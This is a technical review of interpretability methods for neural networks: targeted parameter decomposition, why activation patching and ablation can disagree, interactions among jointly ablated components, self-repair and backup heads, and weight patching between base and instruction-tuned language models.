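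Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a practical standard of making the decomposition robust to ablations that people might actually perform, such as removing the subcomponents that are important only in biology texts. That choice is unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated text by accident, and even if it did, the damage would probably be limited to that text. How much robustness this requires is an open question. The divergence of 40.2 probably reflects more than interference, since the same r_c values caused it across 128 texts, and they think much greater robustness is achievable.

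### Decomposing only part of a network

A researcher who cares about one behaviour may not need to decompose the whole network. They can train the decomposition on only the relevant inputs, as Christensen and Smith did with two sentences. However, a few inputs use only some of the directions in activation space, so training doesn't constrain the subcomponents along the others. Deleting a subcomponent can then have unpredictable effects on other text.

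Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this by training on target inputs and ordinary text together. Each matrix has a limited number of subcomponents and a catch-all component Δ, which is whatever remains of W after subtracting them:

W' = Σ_c m_c U_c V_c^T + m_Δ Δ

On the target inputs, gradient ascent sets the masks for both Δ and the subcomponents, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without relying on Δ. On ordinary text, Δ always stays on and the subcomponents get random masks. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both kinds of input but never to Δ. Mechanisms used only on ordinary text therefore end up in Δ, and the subcomponents learn to interfere with ordinary text as little as possible.

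On the toy network with 100 functions, targeting three inputs recovered exactly the three matching subcomponents. Training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

The choice of target data also determines how finely the method divides the network. For the two prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", it found 77 subcomponents in the four-block language model, whereas the full decomposition has 1,708 that are active on the same inputs. Subcomponents in the same matrix can merge into one if they always act together, in constant proportion, on the target data.

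For CSS, the method found 1,638 subcomponents, with about 90 important at each position. The divergence on CSS under worst-case masks was 0.45. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the model with only these subcomponents, its predictions stayed fairly close to the original model's on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language they tried. The model tended to repeat "the" on English and "count" on Python.

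The reverse test, deleting the CSS mechanisms from the full model, was less simple because many of the 1,638 are also active on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore selected subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating the selected subcomponents damaged the model's predictions on CSS and left its predictions on other languages unchanged.

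In the 12-block model, Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted the subcomponents specific to the numpy and pandas prompts. The model could no longer complete either prompt with its usual abbreviation, "np" or "pd", while its predictions on other text diverged by less than 0.01. When they trained the decomposition on only the two prompts, ablating any of the resulting subcomponents had heavy side effects. They also swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". Swapping is a stricter test than deletion because the decomposition is never trained for it. However, they acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy target.

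Redundancy remains a problem for both full and targeted decomposition. If either of two mechanisms can produce an output alone, the importance penalty favours keeping one and treating the other as unimportant. In the targeted method, the second mechanism then becomes part of Δ. Someone who deletes the first mechanism to erase a fact would leave the second in place.

Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such backups by checking whether ablating a subcomponent did much more damage in the extracted circuit than in the full model. They first tested a toy transformer they had trained to copy a number in two separate attention layers, and found that its decomposition had missed many of the redundant parts. The CSS decomposition showed preliminary signs of the same problem, while the one for numpy and pandas appeared complete. Worst-case masks can't reveal such a backup, because no mask on the second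 mechanism changes the output while the first stays on.

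## Why patching one component and ablating it can give opposite answers

Patching a component can flip a network's answer even when deleting the same component leaves the answer unchanged. The first result suggests that the component controls the answer, and the second that the network doesn't need it. Khemais explains how both results can be correct, using a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which the components' outputs add up and the score is a linear function of the sum.

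### Levels and contrasts

In this model, the network's output on an input x is

F(x) = F_0(x) + Σ_i α_i(x) v_i

Component i writes along a fixed direction v_i, by an amount α_i(x) that depends on the input, and F_0 is everything else. For a subcomponent, v_i is the write direction U_c and α_i(x) is the inner activation h_c. The score, which could be the difference between two logits, selects one answer if it is positive and another if it is negative. If each unit of v_i adds β_i to the score, then

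s(x) = s_0(x) + Σ_i β_i α_i(x)

where s_0(x) comes from F_0 and any bias.

Now take a donor x_A with a positive score and a receiver x_B with a negative one. Patching component i replaces α_i(x_B) with α_i(x_A), which changes the receiver's score by

β_i (α_i(x_A) − α_i(x_B))

Deleting the component replaces α_i(x_B) with zero, which changes the score by

−β_i α_i(x_B)

Patching measures how much a component's contribution to the score differs between the donor and receiver inputs, while ablation measures its contribution on the receiver alone. Khemais points out that neither number bounds the other. Patching removes the component's contribution on the receiver and adds its contribution on the donor, so it has the same effect as ablation only if the component contributes nothing to the score on the donor.

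An experimenter who deletes the component on both inputs can calculate the effect of the patch by subtracting one change in score from the other. The patch result isn't enough to calculate the two ablation results, because raising the component's level by the same amount on both inputs would change both of them but not the contrast, and therefore not the patch result.

In the examples below, β_i is 1 and the receiver's score is −1, so an intervention has to add more than 1 to flip the decision.

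### Redundant components

Suppose three components each have a level of −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor, and the rest of the network adds 0.5 to the score on both inputs. The receiver's score is then 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the donor's is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5.

Patching any one of the three components adds 1.5 to the receiver's score, which raises it to 0.5 and flips the decision. Deleting any one adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5. Deleting two brings it to zero, and deleting all three brings it to 0.5, which flips the decision. Deleting all three also brings the donor's score to 0.5, because the rest of the model contributes the same amount on both inputs.

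Someone who only patched would conclude that each component can decide the answer, while someone who only deleted single components would conclude that none of them matters. When one component is deleted in this example, the other two contribute exactly what they did before, which is enough to keep the score negative. This differs from self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing part and which researchers often use to explain a weak ablation effect.

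### A component with the same level on both inputs

If a component's level is −2 on both the receiver and the donor, patching replaces −2 with −2 and changes nothing. Deleting the component raises the receiver's score by 2, to 1, which flips the decision. The component doesn't help the network tell the two inputs apart, but the receiver's answer depends on it.

The bracket-closing circuit contains a likely example. One subcomponent of the fourth layer's attention output matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a "bias", is always active and strongly influences many later subcomponents. Ablating the circuit's other output subcomponents in that layer did little harm, but ablating the bias essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think the bias probably matters because it sets the typical size of activations, not because it does anything sophisticated.

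Suppose an experimenter patched this subcomponent from "( u , v" into "< u , v". If its inner activation is about the same on both prompts, the patch would do almost nothing, even though ablating the subcomponent does damage. Someone would have to measure the inner activation on both prompts, because it can vary even if the subcomponent is always active. The prediction doesn't depend on the additive model, since replacing a number with an equal one has no effect in any network.

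Larger models also contain near-constant values of this kind. *Massive activations* are a few activations that are far larger than the rest and vary little between inputs relative to their average. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested setting them to zero, and separately to their averages, in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, and concluded that they act as fixed but important biases. Patching in a massive activation's value from another prompt should therefore reveal little of its importance.

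### A component that is silent on the receiver

Suppose a component's level is 0 on the receiver and 1.5 on the donor. Masking the component therefore has no effect on the receiver, as in the earlier example of a subcomponent that responds only to "not". Patching in the donor's level adds 1.5 and flips the decision.

A subcomponent adds nothing to its matrix's output when the activation entering the matrix is perpendicular to the subcomponent's read direction. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as one reason a network may not use all its parameters on every input.

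The subcomponents that carry femaleness in the princess prompt may be nearly inactive in the prince prompt. If so, ablating them in the prince prompt should do little, while patching in their values from the princess prompt could change "his" to "her". The ablation would show that the model doesn't need these subcomponents to predict "his", and the patch would show that later layers respond to them.

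### The reference value explains the disagreement

Zeroing, mean ablation, resampling and patching all replace α_i(x_B) with some reference value α*, which changes the score by

β_i (α* − α_i(x_B))

The receiver's score starts at −1. The table gives the score after each intervention, assuming that half the inputs in the dataset resemble the donor and half resemble the receiver.

| Component | Zeroed | Mean-ablated | Resampled | Patched |
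| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of three redundant components | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 or 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same level on both inputs | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Silent on the receiver | −1 | −0.25 | −1 or 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only zeroing detects the component whose level is the same on both inputs. For the other two components, patching flips the decision every time, resampling flips it on half the draws, and mean ablation never flips it. In each comparison, all four methods act on the same component and input.

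Editing weights and editing activations give the same output when the reference value is the same, so the choice between them can't explain why patching and ablation disagree. A weight edit also affects every other run, which matters for predicting its effects on other inputs, but this can't cause a disagreement about one component on one input.

The formula is exact only when the component's contribution reaches the score through additions and linear steps. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a real network, the effect of a patch also depends on the states of other components.

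### A test in a trained network

Khemais found a disagreement of this kind in a small transformer trained on the key-lookup task, where the displayed symbol is either the key or a stand-in for it. A network that fails to translate a stand-in gives the literal answer, which is the value paired with the stand-in itself.

In this network, patching the output of the first-layer MLP was usually enough to change the answer. The donor input contained the key itself, and the receiver input contained a stand-in. *Recovery* is the fraction of the gap between the receiver's and donor's scores that the patch closes, so a recovery of 1 means the receiver reaches the donor's score. Over 20 new pairs of inputs, the median recovery was 1.043, and the top answer flipped in 85% of pairs.

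Ablating the weights at the same site left the network correct on 57% of stand-in inputs. Correct and literal answers together made up 99.3% of the total, so the ablation damaged the translation step but not the lookup. The patch flipped the answer in 17 of 20 pairs, a much larger share than the 43% of answers the ablation broke, though breaking 43% still suggests that the MLP matters. The small number of pairs doesn't explain the gap, because 17 flips in 20 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 62% to 97%, which is still above 43%.

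Khemais interprets the recovery above 1 as a sign of redundancy, but his additive model doesn't support this. In that model, a component's recovery is its share of the total score gap, so each of the three redundant components above recovers only a third (1.5 out of 4.5). A recovery above 1 requires the rest of the network to have an opposing contrast, which would be about 4% of the gap for a recovery of 1.043. Nonlinear effects could also cause such a small overshoot, since three more layers process the first MLP's output before it affects the score.

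A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that the MLP's output on the donor input pushes the network towards the literal answer. Patching, unlike deletion, would add this push. Checking this would require measuring the MLP's level on each input separately.

The experiment shows that the two methods can disagree about a mechanism that training produced. It tested only one site in one network with four layers, a residual stream 64 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 10 tokens, so it provides little evidence about how often they disagree.

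Khemais made a similar comparison in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model trained on ordinary text. He used five pairs of prompts in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and searched for a circuit of up to six heads and MLPs for each pair. Patching a whole circuit recovered 67% to 100% of the score gap. The effect of zeroing the same circuit differed from the patch's recovery by 0.22 to 0.85. However, he patched into one prompt of each pair and measured the ablation on the other. Under the additive model, there is no reason to expect those two numbers to match, so the gap confirms that they aren't interchangeable but doesn't test the formula.

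### Swapping and zeroing in language models

Guo, Du and Chen (*Beyond Importance*, 2026) compared patching and zeroing more systematically. They tested all 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs of GPT-2-small on 500 pairs of factual prompts, changing each component's output only at the last token. For patching, they drew each prompt's donor from the ten prompts most similar to it in how strongly the model preferred the correct answer and in how much each layer contributed to that preference. They measured the squared change in the gap between the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one. Both interventions changed activations, so editing weights cannot explain any difference between them.

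In one example, GPT-2-small correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th. Across all prompt pairs, swapping the first MLP's output caused 2.31 times as much squared change as zeroing it.

Guo and colleagues interpret such a difference as a sign of the component's role. If swapping does more damage, they say that the component transports content, and if zeroing does more damage, they call it a substrate that the computation needs. The additive model gives these labels a more modest meaning. Suppose a component's level has mean μ and variance σ² across prompts. The average squared change in the score is then

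- β²(μ² + σ²) for zeroing
- 2β²σ² for swapping in the level from an independent prompt

Swapping therefore does more damage than zeroing whenever σ² is greater than μ², that is, when the part of the level that varies between prompts is larger than the constant part. Guo and colleagues derive a similar result, in which swapping, unlike zeroing, cancels the constant part.

According to these formulas, swapping can cause at most twice as much squared change as zeroing. The ratio of 2.31 is slightly above that limit, and the ratio for the first MLP of Qwen2.5-1.5B was 5.37, so the additive model probably leaves out something important about these components. In GPT-2-small, holding the late layers' outputs at their normal values removed 82% of the swap's effect, so most of the damage came from how later layers responded to the new value rather than from a direct contribution to the score.

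The other evidence for the two roles is weaker than it first appears:

- The first MLP ranked first of the 24 components by swapping and only ninth by zeroing. But the zeroing rank appears to use the average drop in the logit gap, where increases and decreases can cancel. Guo and colleagues indicate elsewhere that zeroing also ranks this MLP first when they use squared changes.
- They repeated the comparison with mean ablation, and swapping again did more damage (0.170 against 0.103 on their scale). In the additive model, mean ablation causes an average squared change of β²σ², half that of an independent swap. Any component whose level varies would therefore pass this check.
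- Replacing the first MLP's output with random noise had an effect of 0.101, compared with 0.181 for a matched donor. Some of the damage from a swap may therefore come from inserting any wrong value, whatever information it carries.

A more informative experiment controlled what the donor and receiver had in common. When they differed in both subject and relation (such as ownership or location), swapping the first MLP's output had an effect of 0.214. Keeping the subject the same reduced the effect only to 0.172, whereas keeping the relation the same reduced it to 0.081. The tenth attention layer showed the opposite pattern, and its effect fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject stayed the same. The effect of swapping the first MLP's output therefore depends mostly on whether the relation differs, and the attention layer's effect depends mostly on whether the subject does.

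The pattern reversed on the task of identifying which of two named people receives an object. Zeroing the first MLP did more damage than swapping it, but swapping the tenth attention layer's output did much more damage than zeroing it. A likely reason is that prompts for this task normally end in "to". An MLP in the first layer can have received little information from other tokens, so its output at the last position should be similar in every prompt. In the factual prompts the last word varies, as in "owned by" and "found in", which would also explain why the relation mattered so much there.

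In some experiments, ablation has a clear effect but patching fails to transfer the computation. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to time-arithmetic questions by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. For the most important of these heads, restoring its normal activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

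Quirke then moved that head's activation from a time-addition prompt (the donor) into a time-subtraction prompt (the receiver). If the head carried the instruction to add, the model should favour the donor's answer. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the donor had the same operation as the receiver. The scores of unrelated candidate answers rose too. The patch therefore seems to have moved general context from one prompt to the other. Without the same-operation comparison, the result would have looked like a successful transfer of addition.

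Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type, and found no clean transfer of a computation in any of them. In some control experiments, the same kind of intervention transferred known task representations into prompts that left the task unspecified, and overrode the requested operation in one of three small transformers trained for the purpose. So the method can detect some transferable states, but the real models may store an operation in a form, or in components, that the tests didn't cover.

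## What happens when several components are removed together

The effects of removing components one at a time don't always add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose two inner activations feed a neuron that computes

ReLU(h_1 + h_2 − 1)

and both equal 1, so the neuron outputs 1. Deleting either subcomponent lowers the output to 0, a loss of 1. Deleting both also lowers it to 0, so the joint loss is 1, although the separate losses sum to 2. The neuron needs both inputs, and after one deletion there is nothing left to lose.

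The joint loss can instead exceed the sum of the separate losses. A network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − h_1 − h_2) also outputs 1 on this input. Deleting either subcomponent alone leaves the output at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0, so the separate losses sum to 0 and the joint loss is 1.

Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. In the bracket-closing case study by Bushnaq and colleagues, ablating two MLP subcomponents separately lowered the bracket's probability by amounts that sum to 0.693, more than its original probability of 0.547. In log-odds, the separate drops are about 1.9 and 1.3 and the joint drop is 3.2, so on that scale the two subcomponents act almost independently.

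### Freezing the other components or rerunning them

Experimenters can compute a joint ablation in two ways. In a *frozen* ablation, they remove the chosen contributions and hold every surviving component at its output from the original run. In a *recomputed* ablation, they rerun the rest of the network, so the removal can change the outputs of later components. If only the neuron's output affects the score in the ReLU example, a frozen ablation holds that output at 1, so deleting either subcomponent or both causes no loss. In a recomputed ablation, each of these three deletions causes a loss of 1.

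If the score is a linear function of the components' outputs, each removal subtracts a fixed term, so the frozen effect of removing several components together always equals the sum of their individual frozen effects. This is the additive model that explained the disagreement between patching and ablation. Any departure from it then comes from how the remaining components respond to the removals.

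Editing weights always causes the remaining components to recompute their outputs, because the edited network runs from the start. Ordinary activation patching also recomputes everything after the patch. Keeping the remaining components' outputs at their original values requires further interventions on activations, as in path patching.

The equivalence between weight edits and activation ablations extends to several components at once. Khemais argues this for complete removal. If an experimenter fixes a component's output at zero, it stays zero whatever the component receives, so zeroing several outputs has the same effect as zeroing the corresponding output weights. He did not test the joint case separately, but the argument is sound. The equivalence also holds for partial removal, as long as the experimenter rescales the value that each component computes in the altered run. Masks of one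 half on two consecutive components, with only linear steps between them, leave a quarter of the signal, while inserting half of the second component's saved output leaves half the signal. The results differ because the values come from different runs, not because one experiment edits weights and the other edits activations.

### The interaction between a head and its MLP

Khemais derives the gap between frozen and recomputed results for an attention head and the MLP in the same layer. Let r be the residual stream after the attention layer and g be the function that normalises the stream and applies the MLP, so the MLP adds g(r). Ablating the head removes a vector η from r. The experimenter may also use a matrix Q to project away part of the MLP's output, where Q = 0 leaves the MLP's weights intact.

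The frozen calculation uses the MLP's original output, which leaves (I − Q) g(r). In the edited network, the MLP receives r − η and contributes (I − Q) g(r − η). The interaction term is the difference:

Δ = (I − Q) [g(r − η) − g(r)]

If Dg(r) is the matrix of g's derivatives at r, then a small change of −η in the input changes the output by about −Dg(r) η. The exact formula is

Δ = (I − Q) [−Dg(r) η − R]

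where R is the error from treating g as linear between r and r − η. If a constant Λ limits the curvature of g along that segment, then

‖R‖ ≤ Λ ‖η‖²

In a one-dimensional example with g(r) = r², r = 3, η = 1 and Q = 0, the MLP's output falls from 9 to 4, so Δ = −5. The derivative is 6, so the first-order estimate is −6, which is off by 1. With η = 0.5, Δ is −2.75 and the estimate is −3, which is off by 0.25. Halving the ablation halves the first-order term and quarters the remainder. Only the remainder is second order, although Khemais sometimes describes the interaction itself that way. The interaction generally shrinks only in proportion to the ablation, so a small ablation is no reason to ignore it.

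Ablating only the MLP gives zero interaction, because then η = 0 and the MLP's input is unchanged. Removing the MLP's entire output also gives zero interaction, because no output is left to change with the input. Ablating only the head generally gives a nonzero interaction, even though the MLP itself is intact.

These results concern a single layer. Ablating an early MLP can change what later layers compute, so freezing those layers can give a different result from rerunning them. The effect of Δ on the score equals the full error of the additive prediction only when the layer feeds directly into a linear readout.

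In a companion paper, Khemais gives a formula for Λ that uses the size of the MLP's weight matrices and the normalisation scale. The bound held in all 1,200 numerical checks, but it was about 650 to 2,400 times larger than the greatest curvature he sampled. The bound therefore guarantees that the remainder is second order but doesn't give a useful estimate of its size.

### Thirty-nine ablations of five networks

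To test whether interactions matter in trained networks, Khemais used the five small transformers he had trained on the key-lookup task. These networks can take a stand-in for the key literally, or make the opposite error and translate a symbol that was already the key. In each network, he selected the heads and MLPs for which patching recovered at least 25% of the score gap. He then ablated every subset of them by editing weights, for 39 ablation sets in total.

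In one network, ablating a single head caused one kind of error, and ablating the MLP in the same layer as well replaced it with the opposite error rather than making it worse. With only the head ablated, the network translated when it shouldn't on 93% of inputs that displayed the key, but still answered 96.3% of stand-in inputs correctly. With both ablated, it took 97.7% of stand-ins literally, but answered 99.7% of the other inputs correctly. The intact network made neither error on these inputs.

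The additive model limits when this can happen. Suppose two inputs have the same correct answer, but one displays the key and the other displays a stand-in. The score is positive when the network takes the symbol literally and negative when it translates the symbol. If an ablation removes everything that distinguishes the two inputs, and the contributions it removes from the two scores sum to zero, then both scores become equal to their original average, whichever components the experimenter removed. Any two ablations that meet these conditions therefore cause the same error, so at least one of the two ablations in this network doesn't meet them.

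Khemais gives two explanations for the reversal. One figure caption attributes it to the interaction term, but his measurements support a simpler explanation. For the larger ablation, the removed contributions averaged 6.3 logits in size over a pair, while the average score was 4.2. If the two have the same sign, subtracting the contributions leaves a score of 2.1 in the opposite direction. The additive model can therefore produce the reversal without an interaction, although one may also have contributed.

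For each of the 39 sets, Khemais compared the additive model's prediction with the edited network's output. He measured interaction size as the largest gap between the predicted and actual scores, and accuracy as the share of inputs on which the model predicted the edited network's answer. The rank correlation between interaction size and accuracy was −0.83, so the additive model did worse where interactions were larger. Single-component ablations show a gap of almost zero because his procedure reruns the rest of the network for them, but they don't explain the correlation, which was still −0.81 among 14 new sets with a nonzero gap.

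Some correlation is expected because both measurements compare the same prediction with the same edited network, so a larger error in the predicted score makes a wrong predicted answer more likely. But the result also shows that interactions in these networks are often large enough to change the answer.

Khemais first proposed a cutoff based on 14 sets. None had an interaction between 6.78 and 9.95 logits, and the additive model passed his accuracy tests for every set below this range and failed them for every set above it. When he applied the same rule to all 39 sets with fresh inputs, nine broke it, and seven fell inside the previously empty range. Three of the original 14 moved to the other side of the cutoff. He withdrew the cutoff and claimed only that larger interactions go with worse predictions. A smaller network trained on another lookup task gave a correlation of −0.90 over 15 sets,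 though he had to loosen his criterion for selecting components to get that many.

### Components in different layers

When an experimenter ablates components in two layers, the later ones receive inputs that the earlier ablation has already changed. Let s be the original score, s_1 and s_2 the scores after ablating in one layer only, and s_12 the score after ablating in both. The *cross-layer term* is

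s_12 − s_1 − s_2 + s

The formula gives zero if the two effects are additive. In the ReLU example, with the output as the score, it gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, because the score after joint ablation is 1 higher than the separate losses predict.

Khemais proves that the additive model's total error equals this cross-layer term plus one term for each affected layer. He sets a layer's own term to zero when that layer loses only its MLP. His proof assumes that later layers respond to the removal in both the prediction and the edited network, so the result doesn't apply to a prediction that freezes those layers.

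Of the 39 sets, 18 involve more than one layer. Over 1,440 measurements on these sets, the median size was 0.31 logits for the sum of the single-layer terms, 0.59 for the cross-layer term and 0.30 for the total. The total is smaller than the cross-layer term because the two parts often cancel. In one network, ablating two heads in different layers gave single-layer terms with a median sum of 3.85 logits but a total of 0.11. An accurate additive prediction is therefore weak evidence that the components don't interact. Khemais has no useful bound on the cross-layer term. He bounded how strongly an attention head responds to a change at one earlier token, but has not shown that multiplying such bounds across layers gives a useful one.

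For each of the five pairs of prompts about two named people, Khemais zeroed the whole circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on both prompts. The gap between the two prompts' scores shrank to between 17% and 40% of its original size for four pairs, but only to 76% for the fifth. One head appeared in all five circuits, while most other components appeared in only one.

Three of the circuits contained both a head and an MLP. Khemais ablated one head and one MLP from each, separately and together. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of the separate effects' combined size. The head and the MLP were in different layers each time, and in two cases the MLP came first. These figures therefore measure the cross-layer term and can't confirm the formula for a head and an MLP in the same layer.

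### Self-repair

Later components sometimes offset part of the damage from an ablation, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes self-repair with two quantities. The *direct effect* of an ablation is the change in the output with all other components frozen, and the *total effect* is the change after they respond.

In one study, researchers ablated each layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the predicted token. Late MLPs that normally reduce that token's logit also reduced it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected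 teaches networks to do this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to individual heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the actual change minus the change predicted with everything else frozen, which here is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. It is therefore the interaction term measured at the output.

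Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the effect the ablation removed, so the prediction improved. Part of the self-repair came from the final normalisation, which magnifies what remains after an ablation shrinks the residual stream. Their rough estimate is that this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

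They also found neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier component's output. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron adds −0.7x in response. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. In Khemais's formula, the derivative is −0.7 and the remainder is zero. Self-repair can therefore occur without nonlinearity or a spare mechanism.

Later components respond in exactly the same way to a weight edit and to the matching activation ablation, because they receive the same inputs in both. Khemais cites the Hydra effect, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, as evidence that patching and weight ablation can disagree, but this self-repair only explains why total effects differ from direct effects. A frozen ablation removes self-repair, but only because it holds the later components fixed.

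Freezing selected components can show which ones compensate when others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied the GPT-2-small circuit that identifies which of two people receives an object. Three *name-mover* heads copy the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowered the gap between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the gap by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

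A backup component can be completely inactive until the main component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that, in this case, its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it in the intact network may not distinguish it from an irrelevant component. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main components, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. This growth includes every interaction between the candidate and the removed components, including those among three or more components, so the method doesn't need to test each combination.

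The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Freezing normalisation raised the figure to 98%, so normalisation doesn't explain the result. The evidence for other mechanisms is weaker. The ranking agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

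Vaidyanathan and colleagues found similar dependence on other components when they patched activations. Restoring the output of one name-mover head in a run on a corrupted prompt raised the gap between the names by 2.575, while corrupting the same head's output in a normal run lowered it by only 0.294. They call the difference an interaction effect and prove that it is zero if everything downstream is linear. The effect is closer to Khemais's cross-layer term, which is also zero in a linear network, than to his Δ, which he treats as its counterpart. Δ can be nonzero in a linear network, as the example with −0.7x shows.

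The same study shows that adding up separate effects can be misleading. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their values on corrupted prompts lowered the gap between the names by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the gap by 1.44, so these heads help when the circuit is intact. After the circuit's heads had been replaced, the other 118 pushed the output towards the wrong name, and replacing them too raised the gap by 1.08.

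Some heads that researchers call backups barely respond to the loss of the name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the effects of three such heads stayed almost the same. Another head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and one head switched from harming the prediction to helping it.

Backup heads may also respond to more than the loss of direct input from an ablated head. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared fully ablating retrieval heads in Pythia-410M with removing only their direct contribution to the inputs of selected later heads. Full ablation increased the backup heads' contributions, but cutting the direct connections did not. The response therefore seems to depend on other routes through the network, so an experimenter who cut only the direct connections would miss it.

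Some compensation may result from how layers interact even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families. The strength of each layer's correction depends on the previous layer's output, so ablating the earlier layer should also weaken the correction. This interaction can't explain all compensation, because they did not find it in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented.

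Researchers may also have missed some compensating components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that all those found so far are in late layers, and attributes this to the method used to measure contributions, which becomes less reliable further from the output.

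## Where a behaviour is written and where it only passes through

A component's activation can determine a behaviour even if training stored none of that behaviour in the component's weights. Suppose a base model ignores requests to answer in capital letters, and instruction tuning fixes this by changing one early neuron's weights so that it outputs 1 instead of 0 on such requests. A later attention head, whose weights are the same in both models, passes that output to the last token. Copying the head's activation from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompt makes the base model answer in capitals. Copying the head's weights has no effect because they are identical, but copying the neuron's weights works because the head then passes on the new output.

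### Copying weights from a tuned model

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, built a method on this distinction. They copied one head's or neuron's weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, kept the prompt fixed and checked whether an internal sign of instruction following appeared. To define that sign, they ran the tuned model on the same prompts with and without an instruction and averaged the difference between the residual streams at one token position, which gave a direction v for each layer. They used the layer where adding v to the base model's stream restored the most instruction following, which was layer 17 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B.

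Let F(M, x) be the similarity between v and model M's residual stream at that layer on prompt x. The score of a component c is the average over prompts of

[F(M_c, x) − F(M_base, x)] / [F(M_tuned, x) − F(M_base, x)]

where M_c is the base model with c's weights taken from the tuned model. A score of 1 means that this component alone closes the whole gap between the two models. The matching activation patch uses the same formula, but M_c is then the base model with its own weights and with c's activation copied from the tuned model's run on the same prompt.

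The two interventions insert different values. Let f_base and f_tuned be the functions that c computes with each set of weights, and a_base and a_tuned the activations that enter it in each model. The activation patch changes c's output by

f_tuned(a_tuned) − f_base(a_base) = [f_tuned(a_base) − f_base(a_base)] + [f_tuned(a_tuned) − f_tuned(a_base)]

The weight patch makes only the change in the first bracket, which comes from c's own weights. The second bracket is the change c passes on from earlier components. For the head in the capital-letters example, the first bracket is zero. For any single component, an activation patch that inserted f_tuned(a_base) would match the weight patch exactly.

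Sun and colleagues copy all of a neuron's input and output weights, but only a head's query and output weights, because heads in many recent models share keys and values. Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads but only eight sets of key and value weights, so swapping one set would affect three heads. A head that learned to carry something new through its value weights would score too low, which may make neurons look more important relative to heads than they are.

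The experiments covered six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or only in capital letters. On the capital-letters task, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. Weight patching identified neurons in shallow layers, and the two lists of top components overlapped little.

Sun and colleagues then ablated the top components or copied their weights into the base model. Ablating a few of the heads that activation patching had ranked highest badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little. Ablating the shallow neurons that weight patching had ranked highest did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. Ablating a fairly small set of these neurons caused a sudden collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.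 The important heads also attended more to the instruction's tokens than the same heads did in the base model. These results fit the idea that shallow neurons produce the signal and middle-layer heads collect it and pass it on. However, weight patching ranks components by the effect of copying their weights, so the restoration result, unlike the ablation result, partly follows from how the neurons were chosen.

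To connect the two lists, they took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest and worked out which change to each head's input would most increase F. They then found the 200 neurons whose weight changes contributed most to that change. These neurons overlapped with the ones that weight patching had found directly. For the best-matching head, the overlap averaged 54% to 57% across tasks in the three Llama models tested. Over all 20 heads it averaged 34% to 37%, with individual tasks ranging from 21% to 51%. This is far more than chance, given that the smallest model has over 200,000 neurons. But both rankings depend on the same weight changes and on how sensitive F is to them, so some overlap would appear even if the heads had no special role. Tracing back from randomly chosen heads would show how much overlap arises this way.

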